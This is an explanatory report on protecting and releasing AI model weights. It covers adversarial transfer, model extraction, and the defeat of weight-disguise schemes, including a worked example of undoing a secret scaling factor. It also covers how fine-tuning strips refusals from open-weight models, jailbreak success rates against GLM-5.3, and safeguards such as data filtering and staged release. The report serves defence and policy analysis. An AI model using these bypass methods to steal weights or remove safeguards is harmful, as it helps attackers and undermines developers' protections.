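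Transfer was also stronger when the target was less accurate. It was poor for bicycles and motorbikes, which the classifiers almost never confused, and much better for men and women. This may be because a less accurate classifier has low confidence on more pictures, so a smaller change is enough to flip its answer, as with the email that scored 0.5.

These results come from simple two-way choices, and the attacks could change each colour value by up to 30% of its range. That is nearly ten times the common limit of 8 out of 255, so less visible changes would probably transfer less often. Matching designs may also have helped because the researchers fine-tuned existing networks, so two classifiers with the same design probably started from the same public weights.

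Attackers can partly make up for a poor substitute model by using several, as Google found with Gmail's file-type model. Each time somebody publishes a comparable model, attackers gain another substitute that they don't have to train.

### Private models built on a public base

As the 2023 survey suggested, many private models are fine-tuned versions of public ones. Fine-tuning often changes the weights only slightly, so anyone who can identify the public model already knows roughly many of the private weights.

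A similar public model gives attackers a ready-made stand-in with the right design. It also makes extraction easier, as the earlier tests on image classifiers suggested. But there is less to steal. If a company spends $200,000 on collecting data and fine-tuning a free model, a thief who copies the result saves about that much, not the cost of training the base model.

A public base model is a particular problem for an owner who ships their model on a device. Running a whole model inside an enclave is slow, so some schemes run most of it on the device's graphics chip, where an attacker can see the weights. They disguise those weights and store in the enclave the information needed to undo the disguise. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) describes how attackers get around this protection.

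Some schemes disguise only a few of a model's weights. NNSplitter, for example, replaces 0.002% of them with random values. Weights in a normal model form a smooth curve when sorted by size, but the replaced weights show up as clusters. An attacker can therefore identify the replaced weights, retrain them, and keep the other 99.998%.

Other schemes disguise every weight, but an attacker can use the public base model to undo some of these schemes. Suppose three of the base model's weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.21, −0.48 and 0.41. The owner multiplies them by a secret number, 3, so the attacker sees 0.63, −1.44 and 1.23 on the device. These have almost the same proportions as the base weights, so the attacker can match each one to its counterpart. Dividing each disguised weight by its counterpart gives 3.15, 2.88 and 3.08, an average of about 3.04. Dividing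 the disguised weights by 3.04 gives 0.21, −0.47 and 0.40, very close to the private weights.

Zheng and colleagues compared several schemes, including their own, ConvShatter. They assumed the attacker had up to 10% of the training data and knew which scheme the owner used. The third column gives the accuracy of the attacker's copy divided by the accuracy of a copy built only by querying the model. The last column applies this ratio to an invented case where querying alone gives a copy with 30% accuracy.

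| Scheme | What it does to the exposed weights | Accuracy relative to querying alone | Copy's accuracy in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.60 | 78% |
| Magnitude | Replaces the largest ones | 2.44 | 73% |
| Soter | Multiplies them by secret numbers | 2.25 | 68% |
| ShadowNet | Rescales them and adds noise | 1.95 | 59% |
| GroupCover | Mixes them together and masks them | 1.14 | 34% |
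| ConvShatter | Splits and shuffles them, and adds decoys | 0.56 | 17% |

Magnitude, which disguises only some weights, was hardly better than no protection. Soter and ShadowNet disguise all of them but still leaked a lot.

ConvShatter's ratio of 0.56 overstates its protection, because an attacker who got such a poor copy could ignore the disguised weights and query the model instead, which would bring the ratio back to 1. No disguise can protect better than that, and GroupCover is already close. ConvShatter's more useful advantage is speed. It ran at about 71% of an unprotected model's speed, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

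The paper is an unfinished draft, with a placeholder in its abstract where a result should be, and it covers only image classifiers. Its comparison also omits schemes that keep whole layers in the enclave. Those schemes may have a similar weakness, because an attacker could replace the hidden layers with those of the public base model and train them on the protected model's answers.

Another scheme, eNNclave, keeps the public layers as published and trains only a few layers, which run in the enclave. The exposed layers therefore contain nothing private. But most of the model can't adapt to its new task, which may be why Zheng and colleagues rate its accuracy as only medium.

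### What to drop, keep and add

An owner whose model is only slightly better than a public one can usually drop defences against extraction that make the service worse for honest customers, such as deliberate errors and tight query limits. The case for these defences is stronger if the model has a valuable skill that no public model matches. If the model runs on customers' devices, the owner should drop schemes that disguise only a few weights, because they add complexity and barely hinder a thief. It would be safer to hide everything private in an enclave, or to accept that customers can get the weights.

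Ordinary security for the weights is still worth having, since the owner needs most of it for other files. The owner should also keep protecting unreleased models, which may have a longer lead over public models, and private training data, which a competitor could use to train a model. If a model has dangerous abilities, its developer should protect the weights according to the harm a theft could do to the public, even if a public model will soon take away the weights' commercial value.

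The owner may need to add protection against evasion. To find out, the owner can first download the most similar public models, craft inputs that fool them, and count how many also fool the private model. This test takes little effort and shows what an attacker could do without sending the service any practice queries. If many of the inputs work and an error would do serious harm, the owner can add checks outside the model or switch to a less common base model. A different base model may be less accurate, and it won't stop an attacker who crafts inputs on many public models. Keeping the base model's name secret is easy, but attackers can try the most popular ones.

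## Misuse of published models and safeguards set before release

The attackers described so far want something from a model's owner, such as a free copy or a wrong answer. People can also use a model to harm somebody else, for example by breaking into a hospital's network or getting help with a biological weapon. Because the harm falls on others, the owner may lose nothing.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the reasons to keep them secret, but it makes this kind of misuse much harder to manage.

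### What a publisher can no longer do

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch what customers ask for, ban accounts and switch the model off, but it can do none of this with a copy on somebody else's computer. In The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

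A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training and is published with its weights, but further training can remove it. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, found that Zhipu's public GLM-5.2 seemed to resist manipulative prompts better than other Chinese public models. It added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists such prompts.

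Most people who misuse a published model don't need the skill to remove its refusals, since one person can remove them and share the altered copy. If 500 people independently try to remove a safeguard and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Everyone else can then download the altered model.

A safeguard meant to last has to be in place before release. The developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, keep dangerous material out of its training data, train it to resist later changes, release it in stages, or decide not to publish it.

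### Testing with the safeguards off

If users can remove a model's refusals, its refusal rate is a poor measure of what they could eventually do with it. A better test measures what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe such a test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss model, they trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. This version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other public models did. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish.

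Governments can run similar tests if the developer leaves them time. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

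Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which may matter more than the average. An attacker who made ten independent attempts with that success rate would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and a real company would probably notice before the tenth attempt.

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. AISI says its own tests may do so slightly, because it did not tune the public models for them. After publication, thousands of people may tune a model, and they can keep improving it for years. A publisher should therefore treat a test score as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, and a score just below a danger threshold is not very reassuring.

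### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous information it has learned. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning that information at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested filtering on knowledge related to biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of keywords to pick out documents that may be about the subject, and it takes little enough computing to run on an entire dataset. In the second, a trained classifier examines only those documents and selects which to remove, so that a harmless article isn't removed just because it mentions a virus. According to the paper, filtering takes less than 1% of the computing used for training.

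The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and showed no loss of ability in unrelated ones. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly 2,000 long books. Safeguards added after the main training had generally failed within a few dozen steps.

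Fine-tuning can quickly bring out knowledge that is still in a model's weights, but if the subject was filtered out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model, which requires the right texts and more computation.

The filter fails if the attacker puts the missing facts in the prompt or gives the model a search tool that can find them, because a filtered model can still reason with the information it is given. Filtering therefore protects best against misuse of facts that are hard to find. It is unclear how well the result applies to frontier models, which are much larger and may be able to infer some missing facts from related material. The tests measured knowledge useful for building a weapon, not whether anybody could build one.

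Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out, because most of it is also needed to write and repair software. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Zhipu (Z.ai) built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the new model's hacking skills came from further training on longer and more varied tasks. Filtering the base model's training text would probably have done little to prevent this.

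### Training against tampering

A developer can also train a model to resist tampering. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove a safeguard, then adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. This resembles adversarial training, except that the simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the input. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that safeguards made this way survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

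Qi and colleagues (2024) tested that method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found both much weaker than they had seemed. Small changes to the test, such as different random choices or slightly different training settings, could defeat the safeguards. Defences against evasion that only hid the gradient had likewise seemed stronger than they were.

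Tamper-resistant training may still delay people with little skill or computing power. But if a model would be too dangerous to publish without its safeguards, the evidence does not support relying on this method to make it safe.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. The developer can stop at any point before the weights become public. Offering the early stages through a service is safer than handing out the weights, because even approved recipients can leak them, as happened with LLaMA.

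Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says that, as far as they know, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Screening and monitoring work on Zhipu's own service, but people who run the weights themselves can leave them out.

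Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. This is the company's description of its own programme, but it shows how delaying a wider release can give defenders time to find vulnerabilities. Two weeks is long enough to test a model, but many organisations take longer than that to install a fix.

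*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A temporary restriction is useful only if something changes before it ends, such as software companies fixing the flaws the model can find.

### The assessment of GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable public model for cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. That lag is shorter than the six to seven months Barry reported.

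In May, CAISI judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models and that the gap was growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and cites an independent index on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. If CAISI does exaggerate the American lead, GLM-5.3 is closer to the frontier than CAISI's assessment implies.

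Other tests had similar results. The first three rows below are Zhipu's own figures, which nobody had independently verified when CNA reported them. The last two come from Anthropic and from Irregular, an AI security research firm.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Zhipu | Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
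| Zhipu | Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working attack | 12% | 14% (Mythos) |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, in a similar test) |

GLM-5.3 is about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but mostly worse at exploiting them, especially when an attack takes many steps. This is fairly good for defenders, who have to find a flaw before they can fix it but don't necessarily need a working attack.

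Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so their findings need some independent support. Tests by Irregular provide some, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. Better refusals would have slowed casual users, but not anyone able to retrain the model or find a retrained copy.

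### How much harm the model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging a model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. By this test, a model that can help with a crime may add little risk if existing tools help just as much.

Suppose 1,000 criminals attempt a certain attack each year. With existing tools, 100 of them succeed, and with a newly published model, 130 would. The model adds 30 successful attacks a year. If somebody else would have published an equally good model four months later, publishing this one adds only ten in total.

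GLM-5.3 should be compared with the models attackers could already get. Most attackers couldn't use Mythos without restrictions, but they could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which scored 24% and 32% on ExploitBench in the British and American tests. Zhipu reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The tests may have used different settings, so the real gap could be smaller, but the reported gap is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 added to what attackers could already do.

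It is unknown how many more break-ins this led to. The tests measure ability under laboratory conditions, not the number of victims. The 2024 paper concluded that research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk of public models, and most of the necessary evidence is still missing, even with the results on GLM-5.3.

The marginal-risk test also understates the combined risk when many developers publish in turn. If ten successive models each add 20 successful attacks a year, each developer can truthfully say its model made little difference, but together the models add 200 a year. A regulator should therefore also compare each new model with what was available at a fixed earlier date, such as two years before.

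### Publishing or withholding

Defenders have good reasons to want capable public models. Zhipu argues that advanced security tools should be available to small teams and open-source developers, not only to organisations that a closed provider approves. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that Graphistry, a company that tested GLM-5.2, called it the first public model it would recommend for "frontier-like" cybersecurity work. A hospital can also run a public model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a provider, and no provider can change or withdraw that model.

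Publication also lets outsiders examine a model for backdoors and other flaws. Competition from public models lowers prices and keeps a handful of companies from deciding who may use the technology.

The argument for restriction rests mainly on the fact that publication is permanent. A developer that waits can still publish later, but one that publishes too early can't take the model back. Suppose publication would bring the public $20 million in benefits a month, and there is a 5% chance that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause $1 billion of harm. A three-month test that would reveal the ability costs $60 million in delayed benefits and avoids an expected loss of $50 million, so it is not quite worth doing. It becomes worth doing once the chance of danger exceeds 6%, or if the possible harm is larger. (These figures are invented, and a developer would rarely know the real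 ones.)

The kind of harm matters as much as its probability. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, and a public model may help the company find the flaw before attackers do. There is no similarly quick way to protect the world's population from a new disease. The argument that public models help defenders is therefore much more persuasive for hacking than for biological weapons. A model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon should stay private, even if it has many good uses.

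Withholding a model achieves less if somebody else is about to publish a similar one. It may still give defenders a few months to prepare, and it avoids giving the next developer a better public model to build on.

### What the law requires

US federal policy has mostly favoured publishing model weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor the risks of public weights but not restrict their release. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan went further and encouraged developers to publish. CAISI can test a model and announce what it finds, but it can't order a developer to delay release. For GLM-5.3, it announced its findings after the weights were public.

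California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They have to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. These duties also apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the law counts that as deploying the model.

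The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the documentation. But the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train poses such a risk. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A developer that publishes the weights can't meet the duty to reduce risks by promising to monitor users, so it has to rely on what it did before release.

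The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, has rules on weight security that largely match the substitution argument. The duty to protect a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The second exemption is sensible if the public model is better at everything that matters. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at something dangerous, so a developer who wants to use this exemption should compare the two models skill by skill.
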